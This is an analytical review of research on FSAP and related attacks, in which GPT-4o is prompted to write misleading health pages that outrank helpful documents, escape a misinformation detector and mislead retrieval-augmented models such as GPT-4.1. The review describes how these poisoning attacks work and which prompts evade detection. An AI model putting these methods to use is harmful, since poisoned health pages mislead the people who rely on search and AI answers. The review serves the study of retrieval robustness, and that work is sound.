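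Stance is harder to classify, because a misleading page may have the same tone and layout as an accurate one. The style studies don't test whether stance carries over from the examples. Wang and colleagues supplied the content in a summary, Zeng and Nini supplied a text to rewrite, and Gupta and Ishihara did not check what the reviews claimed.

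## Did the exemplars make the attack documents rank high?

FSAP's documents ranked very high. In the cross-query variant, where the exemplars were misleading pages on other topics, the documents GPT-4o wrote outranked about 90% of the helpful documents on average. But GPT-4o's documents ranked about as high without any exemplars, so these rankings are weak evidence for the theory behind the attack.

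### The ranking results

Bigdeli and colleagues compared the methods by mean help-defeat rate, the average share of a query's helpful documents that an attack document outranks. The table shows their results for GPT-4o, with "up to" marking the highest rate among the four rankers.

| Method | What GPT-4o worked from | Help-defeat rate |
|---|---|---|
| FSAP, cross-query | Three misleading pages on other queries | Up to 96.4% (2020) and 97.2% (2021) |
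| Liar Attack | The query, its description and the side to argue for | Up to 99.2% (2020) |
| Fact inversion | A helpful page on the query | 59–72% |
| Rewriting or paraphrasing | A harmful page on the query | Often below 50% |

The 96.4% and the 99.2% come from the same ranker, one of the two OpenAI embedding models, so they can be compared directly, and the zero-shot documents did 2.8 points better. This gap is too small to show that exemplars do harm, because the 2020 set had only 22 queries. If every query counts equally, a 62-point difference on a single query would produce the whole gap. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) reused the attack documents and lists 193 per method for 2020 and 229 for 2021, but documents on the same query compete with the same few helpful pages, so their results are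 not independent.

The Liar Attack may also have had a small advantage because its prompt included the query's description. The rankers scored each document against the query and that description together, but the formula for FSAP's prompt includes only the query.

FSAP and the Liar Attack, which both wrote a new page for the query, did far better than the methods that edited an existing page. Exemplars can't explain this difference, because the Liar Attack had none.

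Fact inversion had help-defeat rates of 59–72%, which means that it moved pages up only modestly compared with simple copying. Suppose a query has ten helpful pages. Exact copies would have a mean help-defeat rate of 45%, because the copy of the top page outranks nine pages, the copy of the second outranks eight, and so on down to zero. If each copy also scored just enough to beat its own original, the mean would be 55%.

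Rewriting and paraphrasing didn't reliably help at all. In many cases, the results ranked below the human-written harmful pages that GPT-4o had started from.

### From one exemplar to ten

Bigdeli and colleagues also tested the cross-query variant with 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 exemplars. The help-defeat rate rose quickly between one and five exemplars and then levelled off. On the 2021 collection, it settled at about 94–98% for all four rankers. The main runs used three exemplars, so they may slightly understate how effective FSAP can be.

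Fast task recognition would produce a curve like this, but so would the 100% limit on the help-defeat rate. In the Bayesian account, uncertainty about the type of task can shrink exponentially with each exemplar, so the first few remove most of it. One might expect a model learning an unfamiliar task to keep improving with more exemplars, as large models did with abstract labels in Pan and colleagues' tests. But a method that has reached 94–98% has almost no room to improve, so its curve would flatten even if the model were still learning.

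The curve also fits accounts in which the model infers very little. One exemplar is enough to show that the output should be a web article of a certain length and tone. Further exemplars could help by showing which parts of the first to ignore. For example, a single exemplar about zinc supplements in pregnancy leaves it unclear whether the new page should mention zinc too. A paragraph about zinc would make a page about vitamin D less relevant to its query. Three exemplars about different treatments show that the treatment changes with the query.

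A bigger problem is that the test has no result for zero exemplars. The rise shows that five exemplars are better than one, but not that one is better than none. In Do and colleagues' news-summary test, three exemplars lowered GPT-3.5's score, and ten raised it well above that level but hardly above its score with none. FSAP's first exemplar may likewise have distracted GPT-4o from the query, and the next few may have reversed the effect. The Liar Attack's near-perfect rate makes this plausible, although its prompt differs from FSAP's in other ways.

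### A page written for the query

The theory gives no reason to expect high rankings. If a model perfectly recovered the relation between queries and pages in its exemplars, its own pages would rank about as well as human-written misleading pages do. Any higher ranking must come from some difference between its pages and the exemplars.

One difference is that GPT-4o wrote each page to answer one query, while the human authors had never seen the TREC queries. A news report from March 2020 might cover vitamin D in two paragraphs and then move on to hospital capacity, but a page written for the query "Can vitamin D cure COVID-19?" needs to cover only that question.

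A simplified model of an embedding ranker shows how much this could matter. Suppose the vector for a piece of text is the average of the vectors for its sentences. Sentences on the topic point in the same direction as the query, and all other sentences point at right angles to it. If a share w of the text is on topic, its similarity to the query is

w / √(w² + (1 − w)²)

This is 1 for a text entirely on topic, 0.97 if 80% is on topic and 0.71 if half is. Real embeddings are more complicated, but a focused text should still have an advantage. MonoBERT and MonoT5 process the query and the document together, so unrelated sentences in a document may lower its score less with these rankers.

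FSAP's scoring method reduces the advantage somewhat. It counts only a page's best chunk, so unrelated material elsewhere on a long page doesn't lower the score, and a long page has more chunks that could score high. But a chunk of 512 tokens is several hundred words, and many news reports contain less than that about whether one treatment works.

This explanation fits the differences between the methods, since a paraphrased or inverted page can keep the original's digressions, while FSAP and the Liar Attack both start from the query. It also fits the DeepSeek model's results. On the 2020 collection, that model's cross-query documents had help-defeat rates above 94.9%, although only 31% of them argued for the intended false claim. Most of these documents therefore ranked high without reproducing the one feature that makes the exemplars harmful.

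Bigdeli and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly. An easy test would be to have GPT-4o write an accurate page for each query without exemplars. If those pages also outranked more than 90% of the helpful documents, neither exemplars nor false claims would be necessary for the high rankings.

### Do rankers prefer machine-written text?

Some neural ranking models give machine-written text higher scores than human text with the same meaning. This tendency, called source bias, could have raised the scores of all the attack documents, whether or not the prompt contained exemplars. Researchers disagree about what causes it, and their explanations lead to different expectations for FSAP's rankers.

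Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, blame low perplexity, which means that a language model finds the text easy to predict. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier tokens))

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Machine-written text usually has lower perplexity than human text, because language models tend to choose likely words. (Wang and colleagues used BERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, so their version of the measure is slightly different.)

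A Llama 2 model rewrote documents at different settings of temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. Lower temperatures produced text with lower perplexity, and the retriever ANCE gave that text higher relevance scores. Across the temperature settings, the correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on all three datasets. Human annotators found only small differences in quality between the versions.

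Small differences in meaning might still have affected the scores, so Wang and colleagues also used a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity from whether a person or a machine wrote it, and the second predicts its relevance score from that predicted perplexity. Across six retrievers and three datasets, the estimated effect of perplexity on relevance score was negative in 16 of the 18 cases and statistically significant in 10 of them. They describe the effect as relatively weak.

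The regression is less informative than it sounds. Because the first stage uses only one yes-or-no variable, the estimate reduces to a simple ratio:

effect = (machine score − human score) / (machine perplexity − human perplexity)

where each term is an average. Suppose machine versions score 0.3 higher on average and have a perplexity 10 points lower. The estimated effect is then −0.03 per point of perplexity, whatever really caused the higher scores. If rankers preferred machine text for its vocabulary or its tidy structure, the method would attribute that preference to perplexity as well. The temperature experiment is better evidence, since it compares machine-written texts with one another.

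Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for the effect. Developers usually build retrievers by further training a language model to match queries with documents. According to their theorem, under certain conditions, the gradients for predicting words and for matching documents point in related directions, so a change that makes a document more predictable also tends to raise its relevance score. The conditions are demanding. For instance, the averaged vectors of a query and a relevant document must point in exactly the same direction, and the further training must preserve the link between the model's vectors and its word predictions.

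### The case for training data

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, note that earlier studies had mostly tested retrievers after their final training. That training often uses MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. They compared retrievers before and after this training, on collections in which every human passage has a machine-written counterpart.

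The clearest result is for the retriever Contriever. On a collection of scientific claims, the version without MS MARCO training ranked the correct human-written passage first for 27.7% of queries and its machine-written counterpart first for 22.7%. The version with that training ranked the human-written passage first for 24.0% and the machine-written one first for 31.0%. The preference also reversed with training on a second collection.

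Across four retrievers and two collections, machine text had the advantage at the top rank in four of eight cases before the training and seven afterwards. But in three of the four cases where it already had the advantage, the training weakened or reversed the preference. Two of the retrievers also became much worse at finding the right passage on the scientific collection, where one of them put the right human passage first for only nine of 300 queries (3%). The results for those two retrievers are therefore much less reliable than those for Contriever.

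The training text also affected which version ranked first. After Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on human-written passages from the second collection, it put the human version first for 41.7% of queries and the machine version first for 14.6%. When they trained it on machine-written versions of the passages, these figures were 22.1% and 36.7%.

Another test of the perplexity explanation compared pairs of passages with the same meaning. If low perplexity raises relevance scores, the passage with the lower perplexity should usually get the higher score. For the MS MARCO version of Contriever, this happened in only 46.1% of pairs on the scientific collection, slightly less often than chance. To measure the retriever's own perplexity, the test used BERT's word-prediction layer attached to the trained retriever. That layer may not work well with vectors that further training has changed, so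 the result is evidence against the perplexity explanation but isn't conclusive.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, reached a similar conclusion about training after testing 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on every dataset, though not always by a statistically significant margin. The general-purpose embedding models varied. GTE favoured machine text on 13 datasets, while BCE favoured human text on 12. Machine-written passages in these datasets are often shorter, but the five relevance-trained retrievers still favoured them after Huang and colleagues lengthened them.

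They explain the bias as a shortcut. In MS MARCO, the passages marked as relevant tend to have lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest of the collection. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to associate these features with relevance will therefore favour machine text, even if it was never trained on any.

Huang and colleagues tested this by training retrievers that differed only in their negatives, the passages a retriever learns to score low. When the negatives were passages marked as relevant to other queries, so that relevant passages and negatives came from the same pool, the preference for machine text was weak, averaging −0.023 on a scale from −1 (only machine text in the top five results) to 1 (only human text). The average was −0.097 when each query also had a negative from the wider collection,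 and −0.109 when all negatives came from there. This is good evidence that the training data affects the bias, but changing the negatives also changes how difficult the training is. Huang and colleagues call relevance training a plausible contributor rather than the sole cause.

Perplexity has a minor role in their account, as one of the features a retriever can learn to use. Over about 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, the correlation between perplexity and relevance score was between −0.033 and −0.021 for the five relevance-trained retrievers. The strongest correlation explains only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Wang and colleagues' temperature experiment found correlations below −0.8, but it used averages over many documents, which hide most of the differences between individual ones. Perplexity can therefore have a consistent effect on average and still have little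 influence on how a particular document ranks.

### What source bias predicts for FSAP

If relevance training causes source bias, MonoBERT and MonoT5 should favour machine text, since their developers trained them on MS MARCO. The prediction for the two OpenAI embedding models is unclear, because general-purpose models went both ways in Huang and colleagues' tests. The perplexity explanation predicts some bias in any ranker built on a pre-trained language model, and so doesn't separate the two pairs. (Both predictions stretch the evidence a little. The studies tested retrievers that encode the query and the document separately, as the embedding models do, but MonoBERT and MonoT5 don't work this way.)

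The help-defeat rates don't clearly support either explanation. Among GPT-4o's cross-query documents, the highest rate on the 2021 collection came from MonoT5, a supervised model, but the highest on the 2020 collection came from an embedding model. The DeepSeek model's documents scored between 93.4% and 99.6% on the 2021 collection with all four rankers. With rates this close to the maximum, a moderate bias in two of the rankers would be hard to detect.

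The paraphrased pages are more informative because they come closest to the experiments on source bias. GPT-4o kept the claims of a human-written page and changed the wording. Under both explanations, this should raise the page's score, at least with MonoBERT and MonoT5, yet the paraphrases often ranked below the originals. The result doesn't rule out source bias, because GPT-4o may have changed more than the wording, for example by shortening a long page or dropping words that matched the query. But it does suggest that any bias was small compared with the advantage of writing a new page for the query.

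The size of the bias in other studies supports the same conclusion. An average of −0.097 on Huang and colleagues' scale means machine text took about 55% of the top five places, weighted toward higher ranks, and human text about 45%. A bias of this size could help an attack document outrank a page with a similar score, but it could hardly explain why one outranks more than 90% of the helpful pages.

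### The missing control

Bigdeli and colleagues did not run a test that isolates what the exemplars contribute. The table describes four versions of such a test, all with the same model, queries and surrounding prompt. It also states what each version would show if the new pages ranked as high as FSAP's.

| Exemplars in the prompt | Conclusion if the pages rank just as high |
|---|---|
| None | The exemplars don't help with ranking |
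| Accurate health pages, each with its own query | It doesn't matter that FSAP's exemplars are misleading |
| Neutral pages on other subjects, each with its own query | Any examples of pages that answer a query will do |
| FSAP's pages, shuffled among their queries | The link between query and page doesn't matter |

If focus on the query is the main cause, the first three versions should rank about as high as FSAP. A lower rank for the shuffled version would be hard to interpret, because the model might only be imitating the mismatch between query and page.

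The Liar Attack is closest to the first version, but its prompt also includes the description and states which side to argue for. A fuller test would use four prompts, covering every combination of with or without exemplars and with or without a stated side. It should also use more than one language model, since exemplars helped one model and hurt another in Xu and colleagues' tests of PromptAttack.

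The test would also need a more sensitive measure. If attack documents written without exemplars already outrank 99% of the helpful documents, no set of exemplars can raise the rate by more than one percentage point. One could instead measure the difference between each attack document's score and that of the best helpful document, then compare the prompts query by query. This would also be closer to the attack's formal goal, which is to outrank that document.

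### The authors' reply

Bigdeli and colleagues acknowledge that the Liar Attack ranked slightly higher in some cases. They attribute its success to the stated stance and argue that FSAP is a "more realistic and transferable threat model" because its pages copy the structure and style of human-written harmful documents.

Realism could help an attacker, because readers may trust a page more if it resembles an ordinary web article, and a detector may be less likely to flag it. But the help-defeat rate doesn't measure this benefit, which is separate from a high ranking. The argument about transfer is weaker, since an attacker using the zero-shot prompt can move to a new topic without having any misleading pages.

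In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), three of whom had also worked on FSAP, trained language models to carry out attacks using feedback from a ranker. They write that zero-shot and few-shot prompting gives results that vary from query to query because the model has not learned what a successful attack looks like. Their attack changes existing documents, so its results aren't directly comparable with FSAP's, but the criticism also applies to FSAP, whose prompts contain no ranking feedback.

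## Do the documents carry the false claim, and do they escape detection?

The exemplars didn't clearly improve FSAP's rankings, but they may have made its documents harder to detect. Bigdeli and colleagues found that a detector flagged cross-query documents less often than documents from the zero-shot Liar Attack, which is the main advantage they report for exemplars. However, GPT-4o's cross-query documents also supported the false claim less often, and a detector is unlikely to flag a page that contains nothing false.

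### Stance alignment and pass rate

Stance alignment is the share of attack documents that argue for the intended false claim. The detection pass rate is the share of attack documents that the detector doesn't flag as adversarial. GPT-4o classified the documents in both cases. The table gives both measures as percentages.

| Writer and method | Stance, 2020 | Pass, 2020 | Stance, 2021 | Pass, 2021 |
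|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FSAP cross-query | 67.9 | 82.9 | 85.2 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4o, FSAP same-query | – | – | 98.7 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4o, Liar Attack | near 100 | below 50 | near 100 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek, FSAP cross-query | 31.1 | 97.9 | 75.1 | 96.5 |
| DeepSeek, Liar Attack | 35.2 | 87.6 | 74.7 | 92.6 |

When GPT-4o wrote the documents, cross-query documents passed more often than Liar documents, by 11 points on the 2021 collection and by more than 30 points on the 2020 one. But a high pass rate is little use to an attacker if the documents are accurate and mislead no one. DeepSeek's cross-query documents for 2020 had the highest pass rate in the table and the lowest stance alignment.

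### How many documents did both?

The attacker needs documents that both argue for the false claim and pass the detector. Bigdeli and colleagues don't report the share that do both, but we can bound it from their totals. If the stance alignment is s percent and the pass rate is p percent, that share is at least s + p − 100 percent and at most the smaller of s and p.

For example, GPT-4o wrote 193 cross-query documents for the 2020 collection. Of these, 131 argued for the false claim and 160 passed, so the detector flagged 33. If all 33 flagged documents argued for the false claim, then 98 documents (50.8%) did both. If none of the 33 did, then all 131 (67.9%) did both. The same calculation gives these ranges, in percent:

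| Writer and method | Both, 2020 | Both, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FSAP cross-query | 50.8–67.9 | 79.5–85.2 |
| GPT-4o, FSAP same-query | – | 84.3–85.6 |
| GPT-4o, Liar Attack | below 50 | at most 83.4 |
| DeepSeek, FSAP cross-query | 29.0–31.1 | 71.6–75.1 |
| DeepSeek, Liar Attack | 22.8–35.2 | 67.3–74.7 |

These ranges are inferred from the published totals. Bigdeli and colleagues released their documents and the prompts for both judgments, so other researchers could repeat the judgments and count the overlap.

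For GPT-4o on the 2020 collection, cross-query FSAP beats the Liar Attack across the whole range of possible figures, but possibly by only two documents. On the 2021 collection, the Liar Attack's figure should be close to 83.4%, because nearly all its documents argued for the false claim. That is inside the cross-query range, so either method could be ahead. The same-query variant is ahead on that collection, but possibly by only two documents out of 229. For DeepSeek, the ranges overlap on both collections.

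The true figures are probably near the bottom of each range, because a detector should flag accurate pages less often than misleading ones. If it flagged no accurate pages, cross-query FSAP would be about four points behind the Liar Attack on the 2021 collection.

Even in this worst case, harmless documents wouldn't explain the whole difference in detection. On the 2020 collection, 98 of the 131 misleading cross-query documents (75%) would have passed the detector, compared with about 50% or lower for the Liar Attack. On the 2021 collection, 182 of 195 (93%) would have passed, compared with roughly 83%. So the detector flagged FSAP's misleading documents less often. On the 2021 collection, the 34 documents that failed to argue for the false claim may have cancelled out this advantage.

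It's harder to say how much of the advantage came from the exemplars, because the Liar Attack's prompt states which side to argue for, and that instruction could itself make its documents easier to flag.

### What the exemplars conveyed

Stance alignment tests the theory more directly than ranking does, because a page can rank high just by staying close to the query. To align with the target stance in the cross-query variant, the model has to infer from pages about other treatments that it should contradict the evidence about a new treatment.

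GPT-4o did this in most of its documents. It probably wouldn't have done so by default, since the later GPT-4.1, when given no documents, gave wrong answers to only 3 of the 22 questions from 2020 and 3 of the 27 from 2021. The prompt therefore seems to have conveyed something about the exemplars' purpose, although the instructions around them may have contributed.

The three example pages conveyed their form more reliably than their purpose. The cross-query documents ranked high on both collections, but about a third of those for 2020 and a seventh of those for 2021 did not argue for the false claim. When the prompt included a short instruction stating which side to take, GPT-4o argued for the false claim almost every time, so refusal alone doesn't explain these failures. One would expect this pattern if models recognise a genre easily but have trouble inferring how the pages relate to the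 medical facts.

The same-query result, 98.7% stance alignment on the 2021 collection, fits this too. Those exemplars already give the wrong answer to the question, so the model can repeat that answer without inferring a general rule.

A simpler explanation for some of the cross-query failures may be that GPT-4o inferred only "recommend the treatment in the query", which gives accurate pages when the treatment works. Separate stance figures for effective and useless treatments would show whether this happened, but Bigdeli and colleagues report only the overall rates.

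DeepSeek's results say less about the theory. On the 2020 collection, its stance alignment was low with exemplars (31.1%) but hardly better when the prompt stated the side to argue for (35.2%). It may have understood the task and still written accurate pages about COVID-19. On the 2021 collection, exemplars worked about as well as the instruction. (Bigdeli and colleagues describe the Liar Attack's 74.7% as the higher figure, but it is lower than FSAP's 75.1% by one document.)

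### One model in three roles

In the main runs, GPT-4o wrote the documents, judged their stance and served as the detector. This could bias the results, because models acting as judges tend to favour their own output. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a model may also score its own answers higher because they are better, so a fair test needs an independent measure of quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) adds that two judges may give different scores because one is more lenient.

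These studies are about quality scores, so they apply to FSAP only by analogy. Self-preference also wouldn't easily explain why GPT-4o flagged the Liar documents more often, since GPT-4o wrote those too. DeepSeek's documents passed more often than GPT-4o's, the opposite of what self-preference would lead us to expect, but fewer of DeepSeek's argued for the false claim.

Shared mistakes are a more serious worry. If GPT-4o wrongly classifies a treatment as effective, it may write a misleading page about it and then fail to flag that page. A second detector from another developer would help, as would pass rates for accurate human-written pages. Without those, it's hard to tell how much of the pass rate is due to the documents and how much to a lenient detector.

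Detection also seems to depend on the topic. GPT-4o flagged more than half of the Liar documents about COVID-19 but only about 17% of those about other conditions. Its training may have covered COVID-19 misinformation better, or the false claims in the COVID-19 documents may be more obvious.

### Misleading text and machine-written text

Detecting misleading text is different from detecting machine-written text, because both people and machines can write either misleading or accurate pages. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) criticises studies that ask people only whether a text is "real or fake", because this treats a machine's paraphrase of a true story as misinformation.

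People can be much better at judging whether a text is true than whether a machine wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognized false machine-written texts as false 75.1% of the time, but as machine-written only 58.6% of the time. They recognized accurate machine-written texts as accurate 65.8% of the time and as machine-written 44.6% of the time, so they usually thought a person had written the accurate ones.

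*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) reviews evidence that misinformation detectors often judge truth by style, so a flagged document may not carry a false claim. It describes work from 2023 in which fake-news detectors caught machine-written fake news more readily than human-written fake news, but also flagged true stories that a model had paraphrased.

GPT-4o's record as a detector of misinformation is mixed. *VaxGuard* (2025) tested it on vaccine misinformation written by language models. Without exemplars, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.88, where 1 would mean no missed misinformation and no false alarms. The older GPT-3.5 scored 0.96. In *From Generation to Detection*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on two separate tasks, judging the reliability and the origin of nearly 35,000 health articles written by people and machines. They report that the models,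 including GPT-4o, struggled with both.

FSAP's pass rates therefore measure only how often GPT-4o doesn't flag a document as adversarial. A document that passes might still fail a check for machine-written text. GPTZero, for instance, recognised almost all the news articles, forum posts and blogs that GPT-4o wrote in the style experiments.

### What happens when a model reads the documents

A misleading document can also affect people who never open it through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. Amirshahi and colleagues tested how six models answered health questions when given documents from the FSAP study. They supplied the documents directly, so the results don't depend on whether a search engine would have found them. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each answer took the correct side.

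In the main test, each prompt contained one document. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 answered neutrally worded questions correctly, in percent.

| Document in the prompt | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 88.9 |
| Helpful, human-written | 95.3 | 98.2 |
| Harmful, human-written | 70.3 | 37.7 |
| Rewritten harmful page | 86.0 | 60.7 |
| Paraphrased harmful page | 83.4 | 62.9 |
| Fact inversion | 78.8 | 34.5 |
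| FSAP, cross-query | 59.6 | 20.5 |
| FSAP, same-query | 39.9 | 6.1 |
| Liar Attack | 19.2 | 4.4 |

Both kinds of FSAP document misled GPT-4.1 more than human-written harmful pages did, but Liar documents misled it most. This was true of all six models on neutral questions. On the 2021 collection, accuracy ranged from 15% for Llama 3 8B to 25% for GPT-5 with cross-query documents, while no model exceeded 5% with Liar documents.

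Some of FSAP's weaker effect comes from documents that didn't argue for the false claim, but this can't explain all of it. GPT-4o presumably wrote the documents, since the FSAP paper reports all six methods only for that model. With the 193 cross-query documents for 2020, GPT-4.1 gave 115 correct answers. Of these documents, 62 failed to argue for the false claim, so at least 53 of the correct answers came from the 131 that did. GPT-4.1 therefore answered correctly with at least 40% of the misleading cross-query documents, compared with about 19% of the Liar documents. On the 2021 collection, the corresponding figures are at least 7% and about 4%.

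Part of FSAP's advantage in escaping detection may come from documents that make the false claim less forcefully. Stance alignment can't show this because it counts a half-hearted argument the same as a forceful one.

The human-written pages may also partly explain why FSAP's stance alignment was lower on the 2020 collection. Harmful pages from 2020 lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 16 points, while those from 2021 lowered it by 51. If the 2020 pages argue for their false claims less clearly, they are also weaker exemplars. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained models to resist COVID-19 misinformation in particular, which could also be part of the explanation.

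The wording of the question also mattered. When GPT-4.1 had no documents and the question assumed the wrong answer, its accuracy on the 2021 questions fell to 66.7%. With a helpful document, it was 93.0%.

### How much accurate documents help

Amirshahi and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 one helpful document alongside each misleading one. On 2021 questions that assumed the right answer, accuracy with a Liar document rose from 1.7% to 39.1% when the helpful document came first and 45.0% when it came second. With a same-query FSAP document, it rose from 7.4% to 41.1% and 48.8%, respectively. They conclude that order made little difference.

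The helpful document clearly protected the model, but only partly. GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of the same questions correctly without any documents, so its accuracy would have been much higher if it had ignored both documents instead of weighing one against the other.

Larger pools gave more extreme results. When eight of ten passages were helpful and two were misleading, GPT-4.1 often answered every question correctly. When eight were Liar passages and two were helpful, its accuracy on questions that assumed the right answer was 25% for 2020 and 4% for 2021. The tests were small, since the percentages are consistent with only 16 questions from 2020 and 23 from 2021.

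In another test, MonoT5 selected the ten highest-scoring passages for each question from all the documents. More than 90% of these passages came from attack documents, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on neutral questions fell to 24.9% for 2020 and 13.0% for 2021. But the collection included the output of six attack methods, so attack documents made up about 78% of it before ranking. Attack documents would usually be a much smaller share of what a real search engine searches.

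*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that accuracy began to fall even when only a small part of the text the model received was misleading. The experiment used synthetic misinformation, two models and relatively few questions, so it can't establish a general threshold.

*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence* (Amirshahi, 2026) extended the work to checking scientific claims and news rumours. The five models often reversed their verdicts when the evidence was changed to support the opposite one. The order of the documents affected the results, unlike with the health questions.

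Models can follow medical evidence even when it is absurd. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the treatments in reports of real clinical trials with invented words, unrelated medicines, household objects or poisons. Nine models mostly accepted the altered evidence and answered confidently. The questions were about what the studies showed, so the task partly required following the studies. But a prompt that encouraged scepticism helped only a little. Even then, replacing the real treatment raised the share of "uncertain" answers by an average of less than 13 percentage points in every model.
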